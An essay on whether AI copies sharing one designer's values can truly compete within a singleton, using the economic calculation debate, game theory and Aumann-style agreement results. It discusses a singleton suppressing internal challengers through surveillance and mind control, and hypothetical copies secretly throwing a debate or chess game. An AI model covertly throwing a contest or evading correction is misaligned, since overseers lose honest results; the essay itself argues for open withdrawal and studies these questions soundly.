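# Whether agents that share one designer's values can genuinely compete

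## The question, and what copies of one agent may share

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, whether from outside or inside, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A world dictatorship could count, and so could a democratic world republic, or a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking) that nothing else was strong enough to thwart. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some type.

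Much of what people get from institutions depends on there being more than one of each. A firm with a bad product loses customers to a firm with a better one, and a laboratory may be eager to point out a mistake that a rival has published. A singleton has no outside competitor, but it could set parts of itself to compete. The simplest competitors would be copies, meaning agents made from the same mind or model, which may since have received different information or instructions. The question is whether competition among such agents can provide the same benefits as competition among independent rivals, or whether their shared values and information determine the outcome in advance.

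### Diversity inside a singleton

Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. In two places he goes further and imagines a singleton that produces variety on purpose.

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms if more internal diversity helped it achieve its goals. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, scores each of them, discards the weak ones, makes altered copies of the strong ones and repeats the cycle many times. The programmer chooses the scoring rule, known as the fitness function, and the singleton's goals are not among the candidates being scored.

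Bostrom points out that a state that turns bad today faces outside correctives, such as invasion, emigration and the example of better neighbours, whereas a bad singleton would face none. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) adds that, for AI, having only one singleton means having only one attempt at giving it the right values. Bostrom also suggests, in a parenthesis, that a good singleton might reduce the hazard by deliberately keeping up "an internal ecology of different societies", with regional diversity.

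By definition the singleton can put down any internal threat to its supremacy, and Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind control might make it perpetually stable against challenges from within. The different societies would therefore last, as a safeguard, only as long as the singleton wanted them. They could still do some good while its intentions were sound, because it could learn from one of them that a policy it favoured works badly. If its values went wrong, though, the same singleton would decide whether the safeguard survived.

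Bostrom allows that a singleton could arise with no ruler, if every advanced individual and culture came to hold fundamentally the same values. He would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as one agency. On this usage, a million copies with the same values are already a single agency, however fiercely they argue. The personal blog Technically Exists (2018) describes a highest-level agency as one that is not part of any higher agency, and says that in a singleton every other agency is part of the one at the top. These parts can compete with one another, but they can compete for the top position only if the whole permits it.

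Bostrom argues for a singleton because rivalry between independent powers can lead to arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows, and to a rush to colonise space that burns up resources everybody could have used. Someone might want the parts of a singleton to compete because this could bring the benefits of rivalry without those harms.

### An exchange from 2008

Readers argued over this promise in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008). After somebody brought up Bostrom's note, one commenter called a singleton unlikely, or at least suboptimal. The commenter wrote that a machine is a collection of parts under one control and with one end, but that ecosystems and economies seem to work best without central control, with a variety of competing agents and some randomness. The commenter then discussed proposals "to get the benefits of competition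 without actually having competition", which they said were attractive because real competition brings moral problems.

The commenter suspected Yudkowsky of avoiding the problem by supposing that perfect Bayesian reasoners, meaning agents who revise their probabilities exactly as probability theory requires, might agree about everything and so have nothing to fight over. The commenter objected that agents cannot all hold all the available information. This would be inefficient to compute and physically impossible, and perhaps does not even make sense, depending on what one means by an agent. The commenter also argued that a search over a large space of possibilities often goes better from many random starting points, in competition with each other, than from one.

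A climber who always walks uphill in a foggy landscape with many hills will reach the top of one, but probably not the highest. If a random start has one chance in a hundred of lying on the slopes of the highest hill, the probability that a thousand climbers who start independently all miss it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. The climbers can all have the same goal and the same skill, as long as they start in different places and keep climbing from there.

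Other participants were unpersuaded. One reply was that fighting is wasteful, and that it is more sensible to settle battles in simulation, which identifies the winner early and avoids a real fight. Deer already do something like this when they snort at each other. Another was that good optimisation means running trials, inspecting the results, making changes and starting again, which doesn't typically require several intelligent agents. On this view, competition looks so productive among humans because they are bad at managing large structures, though they may get better at it.

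The commenter had an answer to each. The first was that simulating a competition is itself a computation, so the contest still takes place inside the simulation. The second was that some problems are so complicated that a single trial would take an organisation as complex as a corporation or a nation, with agents inside it. In a related debate about AI, Phil_Goetz6 told Yudkowsky and others that one can replace randomness only after understanding the search space. That condition is useful for this whole dispute, since a singleton that already knew where the highest hill was would need no climbers to find it.

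A commenter in the thread argued that rational agents with a common aim would narrow such a search too early. If one of 1,000 random starts in a simulation is doing very well, the others should rationally copy it, since they want to do well too. But then 999 lines of inquiry stop, and the result depends on whether the early leader happened to be on a path to the best solution. It would be better if the searchers were emotionally attached to their own starting points. The commenter thought the sameness of films and video games from large companies was some evidence that this also happens in markets.

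This is a real difficulty for a singleton's copies, but I do not think it shows that they need different values. The example shows that something must keep the searchers apart, and a designer could do that by hiding the scoreboard or by forbidding any searcher to switch before a certain date.

### What rivals are good for

"Competition" covers several benefits, and a group can have some without the others. The thousand climbers provide varied hypotheses, because together they try more possibilities than any one of them would. This helps even if no climber ever looks at another's route.

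Error exposure occurs when a rival finds a mistake because it has both a reason to look and the ability to find it. A colleague who would gain nothing by finding the flaw in a proof may not look for it. Even one who looks hard may miss it if they learned the same wrong lemma from the same teacher as the person who wrote the proof.

Contestability is the real possibility that a challenger will replace those in charge or the aims they pursue. It is the most demanding of the benefits. A government can run rival research teams and publish every error they find, yet still be impossible to remove. It can also rotate its officials without allowing anyone to challenge the purpose they serve, so it matters in each case whether a contest could replace the officials or their aim.

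Economists often argue for competition largely on the grounds that it makes people work harder. Technically Exists describes the free-rider problem, which rivalry helps to overcome. When agencies with their own interests form a larger body, each can hold back its contribution and still get nearly all of the benefits. A prize that only the winner gets discourages this, because an idle contestant loses it. But copies that truly share a final goal may not need rivalry to make them work, because each counts a gain to the project as a gain wherever it falls and so has no comparable reason to hold back.

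Agents that share values may still need something to tell them what to work on. In the 2008 thread, the commenter defended selfish drives by arguing that agents who look after their own interests are easier to combine into a complicated network, because nobody at the centre has to direct each of them. This argument is about coordination more than laziness, so it applies even where everyone is willing to work.

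### Four things that copies may share

People who say that copies of one agent "are all the same" may mean any of four things. The copies may share final goals, which are the things they want for their own sake. They may share information, including records, observations and messages from one another. They may share ways of thinking, including the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence, the methods they prefer and their blind spots. And they may share an evaluator, which is the person, agent, rule or fact of the world that determines who wins a contest between them.

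Suppose a city on a river has two copies of one agent, and both want, for its own sake, that nobody in the city should drown. One copy has spent a month studying rainfall records and recommends building a reservoir upstream. The other has spent the month studying inspection reports on the levees and recommends repairing them first. They share a final goal but still really disagree. Once each has read the other's files, they may well agree, whereas they might never agree if one cared about drowning and the other about the price of farmland.

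Now suppose the copies exchange files, and both underestimate rare floods because the model they came from does. Neither will catch the other's error, however much it wants to win, because it makes the same error itself. The problem comes from their shared way of thinking, so changing what the copies want would not fix it.

The choice of evaluator also matters. If the plans are tested by the next great flood, the outcome can show that both copies were wrong. If a third copy decides, it may well underestimate rare floods too, and reward whichever plan makes the same mistake most persuasively. If the singleton judges by its own aims, a copy that argues against those aims can win only if the singleton is willing to count that as winning.

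Each kind of sameness therefore threatens a different benefit. Shared information and shared ways of thinking narrow the range of hypotheses, and agents with the same blind spot also can't expose each other's errors there. Shared final goals do little harm to either benefit, judging by the levee case, but they remove the usual motive for challenging the aims of whoever is in charge. If every contestant is judged by the same evaluator, none of them may be able to correct an error in its standard. So we can learn little about shared values from an experiment in which copies fail to correct each other until we know what else they shared.

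### Goals for the length of a contest

Agents with the same final goal can still have opposing goals for a short time. An assigned goal, such as winning a game or defending a thesis, is one that an agent receives for the length of a contest. Two friends playing chess each try to win, though neither wishes the other harm. Similarly, the city could assign one copy to argue for the reservoir and the other for the levees, whatever each believes.

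A problem arises when a copy's assigned goal conflicts with its final goal. Suppose the copy arguing for the reservoir discovers that the site lies on a geological fault, and that nobody else knows. Silence would serve its assigned goal, but telling the city at once would serve its final goal, that nobody should drown. If the copy speaks up, it helps the city but stops competing in the middle of the contest, whereas if it keeps quiet, it competes genuinely but defeats the contest's purpose.

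One answer to the larger question is that these can all be real competitions with a common purpose. The contestants try to win without knowing who will, and the result changes what gets built. They can share values and still not know how high the river will rise. On this view, the friends' chess game is a genuine contest, and the players' affection for each other doesn't determine who wins. Complete knowledge of the game would spoil it. Phil_Goetz6 feared that life in the far future might become like chess for someone who already knows the entire game tree, and no longer be interesting. A singleton without that kind of knowledge can still learn from its own contests.

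The opposing answer is that the copies are role-playing with a known end. The singleton chose the contestants, the rules and the prize, and can call off the levee dispute, even if the winner is not yet known. The loser loses nothing that it wants for its own sake. No result can remove the singleton or its aims unless it has agreed to that beforehand. This complaint is close to the old charge that an artificial market is only play. Someone who holds this view can accept that the contest turns up useful facts about floods and still deny that anything important was at stake between the contestants.

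A designer might try to answer the complaint by making victory a final goal for each copy, one it wants for its own sake and keeps after the contest ends. The copies would then have a great deal at stake, but they would no longer share one designer's values.

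## Philosophical and economic arguments over what makes competition genuine

The charge that an artificial market is only play comes from a dispute among economists about whether a state that owned everything could use its resources sensibly. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the dispute in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He argued that nobody in a socialist state buys or sells factories, ores or machines, so these things have no prices that reflect real conditions. Without such prices, he argued, a planner cannot tell which of several workable methods is cheapest.

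Peter Boettke and Virgil Storr illustrate this in their foreword to the 2015 edition of Don Lavoie's *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985). They imagine a choice between brick and platinum for building houses. Even if platinum made better houses, it is much scarcer than brick and has more valuable uses. In a market economy, the builder learns this from platinum's price.

Mises had in mind a case close to a singleton. In *Socialism* (Econlib edition), he assumes a socialist community that covers the whole world and so has no foreign relations. He later wrote that Soviet Russia and Nazi Germany could keep books and make plans only because they could look up prices abroad, which a singleton could not do.

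### Lange's artificial market

The Polish economist Oskar Lange joined the debate in 1936 and 1937 by proposing market socialism, according to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*. The government would own the major industries, and a Central Planning Board would set prices.

Households in this scheme still choose what to buy and where to work, so there is what *Capitalism as socialism* calls a "genuine market" for consumer goods and for labour, but none for capital goods such as machinery. The board announces prices for capital goods, and every manager takes them as given, much as a small farmer takes the price of wheat. Managers then follow two rules: they choose the combination of inputs with the lowest average cost, and they expand production until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.

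The board's first prices will be wrong, and it finds this out by watching its warehouses. Suppose it prices timber at 40 a load. The sawmills follow their rules and cut 20 loads a week, but the builders want 50, so stocks fall by 30 loads a week. The board raises the price to 70. The sawmills then cut 35 loads and the builders take only 20, so timber piles up and the board lowers the price to 60. The sawmills now cut 30 loads, the builders take 30, and the board can leave the price alone. It has found the right price without studying any sawmill's costs or any builder's plans.

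This was a good answer to people who thought planners could never collect enough information, and Boettke and Storr concede that most economists believed Lange had won. But "competition" is an odd word for what the managers do. In a passage the blogger Mitchell Langbert quotes, Lange writes that managers no longer try to maximize profit and instead follow rules the board imposes. No sawmill tries to take customers from another or would gain anything by doing so.

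Langbert himself objects that political and bureaucratic processes are too inflexible for the board to change its prices as often as it would need to. That may be true of ministries, but a singleton made of fast machines might not have this problem.

### Mises on playing market

Mises replied to the market socialists in *Human Action* (1949), in the part titled *Social Cooperation Without a Market*. He wrote that they want people "to play market as children play war, railroad, or school" and do not understand how such play differs from the real thing.

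Mises makes the best-known charge of pretence, and he thinks the trouble is that one will controls all the means of production, not that people share the same values. He is willing to assume that a mysterious power makes everyone agree with one another, and with the director of the economy, about ultimate ends. He also lets the director's experts answer every technical question correctly. The remaining problem, he says, is only about means. Crampton and Farrant quote a stronger remark of his, that even angels could not form a socialist community if they had only human reason.

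Mises argues that a single owner lacks investors. Lange's managers run the sawmills that exist, but somebody must still decide whether there should be more or fewer, and in a market economy the people who decide this stand to lose their own money. "One cannot play speculation and investment", Mises wrote. He considers the suggestion that the director lend funds to whoever bids the highest interest rate. He objects that bidders who own nothing lose nothing by promising too much, so the funds would go to the least scrupulous visionaries and scoundrels.

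Copies that share a final goal, such as the city's prosperity, have no reason to promise returns they do not expect. Overoptimistic bids are harder to prevent, because honest estimates differ and the highest bid tends to come from the copy that overestimates the most. Suppose a hundred copies each assess a project that will return 5 per cent, and their honest errors are spread evenly from three percentage points too low to three too high. The winning bid will be close to 8 per cent.

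A market deals with this by taking money away from people who keep making the mistake. Mises says that it tests entrepreneurs again every day and eliminates those who fail. A singleton could copy this by giving each agent a budget that shrinks when its projects lose money, and researchers have since had AI agents trade in an auction economy. The agent doesn't need to suffer from its losses, as long as it loses the power to make the next investment. Mises would presumably reply that the director still decides how large the budgets are, what counts as a loss and whether to refill an empty account. If the director gave up these decisions too, the agents would become the true directors, and Mises thinks they would face the same calculation problem that the director could not solve.

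Mises's other argument is that trial and error works when we can recognise the right answer by some mark that does not depend on how we searched. A man who has mislaid his wallet recognises it when he finds it. Paul Ehrlich tested hundreds of drugs against syphilis before he came to number 606, which killed the microbe without harming the patient. But someone who guesses that 46 times 161 is 7,406 has to do the multiplication to know whether the guess is right. An entrepreneur can recognise success by profit, but Mises argues that a socialist director has no way to calculate profit without prices for the factors of production.

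I think this is the more serious of the two difficulties for a singleton, because it concerns the evaluator. Copies searching for a drug can compete as genuinely as rival firms, because a test can show whether a drug kills the microbe. When copies disagree about how much timber should go into houses and how much into boats, there is no such test until somebody supplies one. The singleton might supply one based on its own aims. It could also let the people who live under it buy houses and boats with their own money, so the verdict would come partly from outside the copies. Mises accepts that a socialist state could have such a market for consumer goods.

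### Rivalry, equilibrium and discovery

Lavoie argues that the two sides in this debate meant different things by competition. The Austrians meant rivalry, a clash of purposes, as when two builders bid for the same timber and at least one has to change their plans. Lange and other neoclassical economists meant an equilibrium in which everyone takes prices as given and nobody has a reason to do anything different.

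The blog post *In the Calculation Debate, the Marxists, Austrians, and Neoclassicals Differed* (2020) reprints passages in which Lavoie points out that equilibrium models replace rivalry with an imaginary auctioneer, who adjusts prices until supply and demand match. Once economists accept the auctioneer, it seems quite plausible that a planning board could do the same job. Kirzner draws on Lavoie in *The Economic Calculation Debate* (1988) and argues that economists such as Lange read Mises from this point of view and did not see how seriously they misunderstood him.

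Lavoie finds the market socialists unclear about whether their managers were supposed to be rivals. If they were not, the scheme only imitates the end state of a competition that never took place. If they were, he asks what is left of common ownership, since the managers are fighting over things everybody is supposed to own together. One can similarly ask in what sense a singleton's copies still share its values if they really fight.

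Agents that share a final goal can still compete over the means to it. Suppose that the copy in charge of the levees and the copy in charge of the reservoir both want the same 30 loads of timber. Their plans clash because only one of them can have it, even though each wants it to keep people from drowning. According to Boettke and Storr, prices that reflect scarcity require rivalry over the means of production, and the timber is one of those means. But the copies must disagree about where the timber would do the most good, because otherwise they have no reason to bid against each other.

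Friedrich Hayek, who sided with Mises, published a sharp rejoinder to Lange in 1940. Lange promised to reply that autumn but did not address the argument until 1967, according to *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (Kowalik, 1987). In 1945 he told his publisher that his study was too far from his present view to be worth revising. Kowalik thinks the most obvious explanation is that Lange had moved towards a mixed economy with a full market mechanism. A change of mind is weak evidence about who was right, but it does suggest that Lange was no longer satisfied with the imitation market he had designed.

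Hayek made the most general version of his argument in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (translated 2002). He claims that only our ignorance justifies competition, since it would be "patently absurd" to hold a contest if we knew in advance who would win. He sees competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or at least unused, and he thinks it matters only so far as nobody could have predicted its results. He therefore finds the textbook notion of perfect competition strange, because it assumes that everyone already has the knowledge that competition is supposed to produce.

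He also thinks people misunderstand incentives. Prices get people to work harder, but their more important function is to show people what to work on. Even copies that work willingly would still need some way to learn whether the city is short of timber or cement.

Hayek's examples of useful contests include sporting events, examinations, government contracts and prizes for poems. Each can have a single sponsor with a single purpose, such as getting a bridge built cheaply. The sponsor still learns something, because it didn't know which firm could build the bridge most cheaply. So if ignorance of the result justifies a contest, a singleton can have good reason to hold one too.

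Hayek's separate argument against organisations is that an organisation serves one ranking of ends and only its managers' knowledge can affect what it does, whereas a market serves the various ends of all its participants and uses what each of them knows. A singleton whose copies share its values would serve one ranking of ends, but whether it could use only the knowledge at the top seems to depend on how it is set up. A government that asks for bids on a bridge uses what the builders know, even though the minister does not know it. A singleton could do the same if it let its copies act on what they had found out without first explaining it to the centre.

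Hayek accepts the awkward consequence that if we use competition only where we do not know the facts, we cannot check afterwards whether it found them all. He thinks we can only compare societies that use competition with societies that do not, and he is confident that those that use it do better. A singleton would have no other society to compare itself with. It could test its contests on questions whose answers it already knew, but Hayek says the results would be of little interest. That seems too harsh, since testing doctors on cases where the diagnosis is known tells us something about how they will do on others.

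Unpredictable results can also be bad ones. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that nobody can foresee the consequences of competition in innovation, so it is ambiguous whether that competition serves the common good. A singleton would have a reason to keep the power to stop a contest that was going badly. Whether keeping that power would make the contest pointless depends on what we mean by a result being settled in advance.

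### Three meanings of "settled in advance"

Someone who says the outcome of a contest between copies is settled in advance might mean that prior causes determine it, that the designer knows it, or that the designer has chosen it.

Two chess programs that contain no random element and always start from the same settings will play the same game every time, so the result is fixed before the first move. A programmer who wants to know which one wins will still usually have to run the game. The answer to a multiplication is also fixed in advance, but that does not make working it out pointless. If a fixed result did make a contest pointless, every market and tennis match in a deterministic world would be pointless too, and the objection would not be specific to copies.

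A designer learns less from the result of a contest the more confidently they can predict it. Information theory measures how much one learns from a result, on average, in bits. If the designer thinks two sides have an even chance, the result provides one bit, the same as the toss of a fair coin. If the designer is 90 per cent sure who will win, it provides about 0.47 bits, and at 99 per cent only about 0.08. A designer who is certain learns nothing from hearing who won, but might still learn something from watching. A chess teacher who is sure to beat a pupil, for example, can find out how the pupil defends a bad position. Knowing the result in advance therefore makes a contest useless only for finding out who will win.

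A designer can also choose the result of a contest without knowing much about how it will go. Suppose the city holds a debate between the reservoir copy and the levee copy, but will appoint a new judge if the levees win. Nobody can foresee the arguments, and the engineers may learn a lot from them, but the debate cannot change what the city builds. Something like this seems to have happened in Hungary, which brought market mechanisms into its planned economy in 1968. *Oskar Lange's Market Socialism* cites the finding of Janos Kornai and other Hungarian economists that even in the reform's best period, these mechanisms remained subordinate to the central planners' preferences.

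A designer can choose the rules of a competition without choosing its result, just as the people who wrote the rules of chess did not decide who would be world champion. A power to overrule the result falls between choosing the rules and choosing the result, and how much harm it does depends on how often the designer would use it. If the city would overrule the judge only when a plan was certain to flood the hospital, the debate would still decide nearly everything, but it would decide nothing if the city would overrule any verdict it disliked.

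A designer that gives its copies its own final goals ensures that the winner will want what the designer wants, so a contest among the copies over what to want would be pointless. But the designer has not chosen which copy is right about a factual question, such as whether it will rain, and may not know which one is.

A contest can meet Hayek's condition and still be of little use, because the condition does not guarantee that the contestants can discover anything. If both copies underestimate rare floods, the result will be wrong about floods even if the designer neither knew nor chose the winner.

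### Two friends at chess

When Mises compares the artificial market to children playing war, he overlooks that some games involve real competition. Children playing war only pretend to shoot each other, but when children race to a gate, they really run and one of them really gets there first, even though the result may soon matter to no one.

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave an account of such play in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he described playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole much more easily by carrying it there, but accepts the rules against this because without them there would be no golf. The golfer has to try to get the ball into the hole during the game, but doesn't need to care about doing so at other times.

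C. Thi Nguyen builds on this in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguishes achievement play, in which people play because they value winning, from striving play, in which they adopt the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. A striving player's aim is temporary but real while it lasts, because someone who does not try to win does not experience the struggle.

The strongest reply to the claim that agents with a common purpose can only pretend to compete is that their common purpose can give each of them a reason to try to win. Two friends, Ana and Ben, might play chess because they like spending the evening together, and both know that this is why they are playing. Ben still takes a bishop because doing so wins a pawn. His larger purpose explains why he took up the aim of winning, and that aim explains his moves.

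Now suppose that Ben would throw the game whenever doing so served their larger purpose. Ana has had a bad week, so when Ben sees a checkmate in three moves, he moves a pawn instead because he thinks she would enjoy the evening more if she won. This is kind, but her victory is no longer evidence about who played better.

The harm extends to the games Ben didn't throw. Suppose the two are equally strong, so Ana would win half of their honest games, leaving draws aside. If Ben throws 20 games in a hundred, she wins those and half of the other 80, for a total of 60. If she knows that he throws games but not which ones, she has to discount every win by a third. If she doesn't know, she will come to believe she is the better player.

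If Ben smelled smoke, said so and stopped the game, he would also be putting the larger purpose above winning, but he would leave no false result behind. This suggests what the copy from the previous section could do when it is arguing for the reservoir and discovers a geological fault under the site. It can withdraw from the contest openly and say what it has found, but it should not carry on as the reservoir's advocate and quietly argue badly.

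Copies that share a final goal have a good reason to keep to such a rule, since a contest is worth more to all of them if nobody throws it. That reason supports having the rule, but breaking it will sometimes look better. Suppose that halfway through the debate the reservoir copy becomes convinced that the levees are the better plan. It could say so, or it could reason that its own earlier arguments might sway the judge and that it would save lives by letting the reservoir's case collapse. If it let the case collapse, it would be substituting its own judgement for the judge's. That would do no harm this time if the copy was right, but if it was wrong, the city would have heard only a weak case for the better plan and would not know that the copy had weakened it on purpose.

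This problem is worse when the copies also share a way of thinking. Suppose both are biased toward levees because the model they came from is. The copy defending levees will argue well and the copy defending reservoirs will be inclined to argue badly, so the debate will seem to confirm the bias it was supposed to test. Two unrelated debaters with different biases would be less likely to skew the debate in the same direction.

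People have some protection against this temptation because, as Nguyen describes, players become absorbed in a game and their ordinary purposes recede while they play. An artificial agent may not get absorbed in the same way, and it might be able to ask before every move whether the move serves its final goal. Such an agent could become what Suits calls a trifler, someone who makes legal moves without trying to win. A copy might also have the opposite problem and go on wanting to win after its contest was over, much as Nguyen worries that the simple, clear goals of games can take over people's values outside them.

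The chess example is also limited because Ana and Ben do not play to decide whether they should remain friends. If the larger purpose gives them their reason to play, the game is a poor way to challenge that purpose, however hard they try to win.

### Mill's sincere opponent

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that people who know only their own side of a case know little even about that side. He says they must hear the objections from people who believe them and defend them as well as they can. Hearing them from their own teachers isn't enough, since the teachers state the objections in their own way and supply refutations along with them.

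This seems to rule out the copy that argues for the reservoir because the city told it to. But a few lines later Mill writes that if important truths have no opponents, we must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments the most skilful devil's advocate could think of. He also praises Cicero for studying his adversary's case at least as hard as his own. Later in the chapter he regrets that, as people come to agree, they lose the benefit of having to defend what they believe, and he wishes teachers would find a substitute for it.

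These passages fit together if Mill wants the best case for the other side and thinks believers are most likely to provide it. A teacher who thinks a view is false may never have felt its appeal, and may stop looking for arguments after finding enough to refute, while a believer keeps looking. On this reading, sincerity is valuable because it usually leads to a stronger case. An assigned advocate who found every argument a believer would, and put each as well, would give the listener all that Mill asks for. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether assigned advocates do as well as believers in practice.

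Even so, a perfect assigned advocate cannot supply everything a believer can. If a careful hydrologist has read all the reports and still believes in the reservoir, her belief is some evidence for it. An advocate's performance is not evidence of that kind, because the advocate would have defended the levees if the city had asked. The listener may also find it hard to tell whether an advocate is holding something back. And an advocate stops working on the case when the assignment ends, while a believer who loses the debate may return the next year with better data.

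A singleton's copies could meet Mill's demand on many questions. The copy that spent a month with the rainfall records believes in the reservoir, so its dissent is authentic even though it shares its opponent's final goal. It could keep its belief after losing and go on collecting data, if the singleton let it. But the copies cannot meet the demand when the question is whether the final goal itself is good. A copy that shares the goal can list the objections to it, perhaps skilfully, but it cannot believe they succeed and still share the goal. The singleton would have to listen to agents with other values to hear those objections from someone who believes them.

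## Formal models of agreement and shared error among copies

In 2008, a commenter suspected Yudkowsky of assuming that perfect Bayesian reasoners agree about everything. The commenter was probably thinking of a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann considered two people who start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence, and then learn different things. He proved that if their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

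An example shows why. Suppose 36 people sit in a hall in six rows of six. If four people in every row wear glasses, then 24 people in the hall do, so there can't be just two in every column. Now suppose one agent knows which row a person sits in, another knows the column, and both want to know whether that person wears glasses. If it is common knowledge that the first agent's probability is two thirds, that probability must be the same whichever row the person might be in, so two thirds of the whole hall wear glasses. If the second agent's probability is also common knowledge, the same argument applied to columns shows that it must be two thirds too.

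### Two surveys of one site

Aumann's theorem describes where two agents end up, and the following example shows how they might get there. Suppose the city has surveyed its reservoir site, and such sites come in five types. The numbers below show in how many of every 100 cases each plan is better. They come from an example in Milgrom and Stokey (1982), *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, but the flood story does not.

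| Type of site | Reservoir is better | Levees are better | Reservoir copy's survey shows | Levee copy's survey shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Both copies know this table, but each sees only its own survey. Suppose the site is type 3. The reservoir copy knows that the type is 3 or 4, and the reservoir is better in 20 of those 30 cases, so it puts the probability that the reservoir is better at 2/3. The levee copy knows that the type is 2 or 3, and puts that probability at 1/3. They disagree even though they have the same prior.

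The reservoir copy now announces its 2/3. The reservoir copy would have announced 5/9 if its survey had shown "1 or 2", and 1/5 if it had shown "5", so the levee copy infers that it showed "3 or 4". From this and its own survey, the levee copy concludes that the type is 3 and announces 1/2. At a type 4 site the reservoir copy would have heard 3/4, so it also concludes that the type is 3 and moves to 1/2.

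Each copy treats the other's number as a clue to what the other has seen, so the number they agree on need not fall between their starting points. At a type 4 site, the copies would have started at 2/3 and 4/9 and both ended at 3/4, which is higher than either.

This reasoning doesn't depend on what the copies want. If the levee copy secretly hoped the city would flood, the same honest announcements would still have led it to the same probability. Two enemies who shared a common prior and talked honestly would therefore agree about the facts, just as two friends would.

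The theorem also doesn't predict which side will prevail. Before the surveys, nobody could have known whether the copies would settle on 1/2, 3/4 or something else, so the city still learns something from bringing them together. But it loses the sincere opponent that Mill wanted. Once the copies have talked for long enough, each has no more confidence in its own plan than the other copy has in that plan, so a city that wants to keep hearing from a believer would have to keep them apart.

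### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that two agents with a common prior will eventually reach the same probability if they take turns announcing their probabilities and revise them each time, provided each agent's evidence can take only finitely many forms. This can take a long time, and there may be no visible progress. For any number of steps, there is an example in which the two agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities at every step until the last, when they agree.

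*We Can't Disagree Forever* also shows that the agreed probability can differ from the one the agents would have reached by showing each other their evidence. A review of the paper on the forum LessWrong illustrates this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether the two numbers match. Whatever either of them rolls, the chance that the other rolled the same number is 1/6. They announce 1/6 to each other and learn nothing, because each would have said 1/6 after any roll. If Alice instead told Bob that she had rolled a six, he would know whether their numbers matched.

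Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. If the dice are very slightly uneven, so that each of the six sides has a different chance between 16.4 and 17 per cent, Bob can work out Alice's roll from the probability she reports. But he has to notice a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. If both rounded to the nearest 5 per cent, they would say 15 every time and be stuck again. The cases are rare for agents who report exact probabilities and draw every conclusion from them, so the result is somewhat reassuring for a singleton only if its copies do both.

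Agents who say even less may do worse. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who announce only the action they expect to be best, and shows that the value of the agreement they reach decays exponentially as the problem requires more communication. A committee of copies could therefore agree quickly on a plan while missing most of what its members collectively knew.

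*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational agents with a common prior, unless one agent claims to be certain and the other does not immediately agree. In one of the paper's examples, the two agents say 1/4 four times in a row, as if they had nothing left to discuss, and then both move to 3/4. So a city that saw its copies repeating different numbers couldn't conclude that they had different priors, or that they were only pretending to disagree.

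### Why copies would not bet against each other

A singleton might prefer a betting market to a conversation because the odds would show what the copies believed. Milgrom and Stokey designed their example with five types to show why there might be no bets.

Suppose the levee copy can bet the reservoir copy a dollar, at even odds, that the levees will turn out better than the reservoir. At a type 3 site, each copy thinks it has a two-thirds chance of winning, so both accept if neither considers why the other is willing. They still accept if they reason one step further. The reservoir copy knows that the site is type 3 or 4 and that the levee copy would want the bet in either case, so it concludes that it learns nothing from the levee copy's acceptance.

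The copies do stop betting if they reason further. At a type 1 site, the levee copy would know the type and refuse. So if the reservoir copy's survey shows "1 or 2" and the levee copy accepts, the type must be 2, where the reservoir copy would lose three times out of four. The reservoir copy should therefore refuse whenever its survey shows "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, the levee copy should refuse whenever its survey shows "4 or 5". That leaves only type 3, where each copy has an even chance of winning, so a copy with even a slight dislike of risk will decline.

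The general result is Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem. It assumes that traders dislike risk, have already made every trade that would benefit them all, and agree about how to interpret new evidence, even if their priors differ in other respects. When each of them then receives private information, there is no further trade that all of them will accept, whatever the rules of the market. The only remaining motive to trade is the hope of a favourable bet, and another trader's willingness to take the other side is a reason to think the bet unfavourable. Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Groucho's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

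Copies with a common prior would agree about how to interpret evidence, so a betting market among them would have no speculative trade. They might still trade for other reasons. A copy building a levee may have cement but need timber, or a copy may want insurance against losing its materials in a storm. Those trades would reveal something about the copies' needs, but perhaps only a little about which copy is right.

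The city could also pay for the information. It might offer tickets that pay a dollar if the reservoir is better, starting at 50 cents because the reservoir is better in 50 of the 100 cases. The reservoir copy at a type 3 site thinks a ticket is worth about 67 cents and buys one. The city raises the price with every purchase and can estimate what the copies believe from the price at which they stop buying. It should expect to lose money to copies that know more than it does, and this loss is the subsidy that makes them trade. Copies that care only about the city gain nothing by taking its money, so the city would also have to assign them the goal of making a profit.

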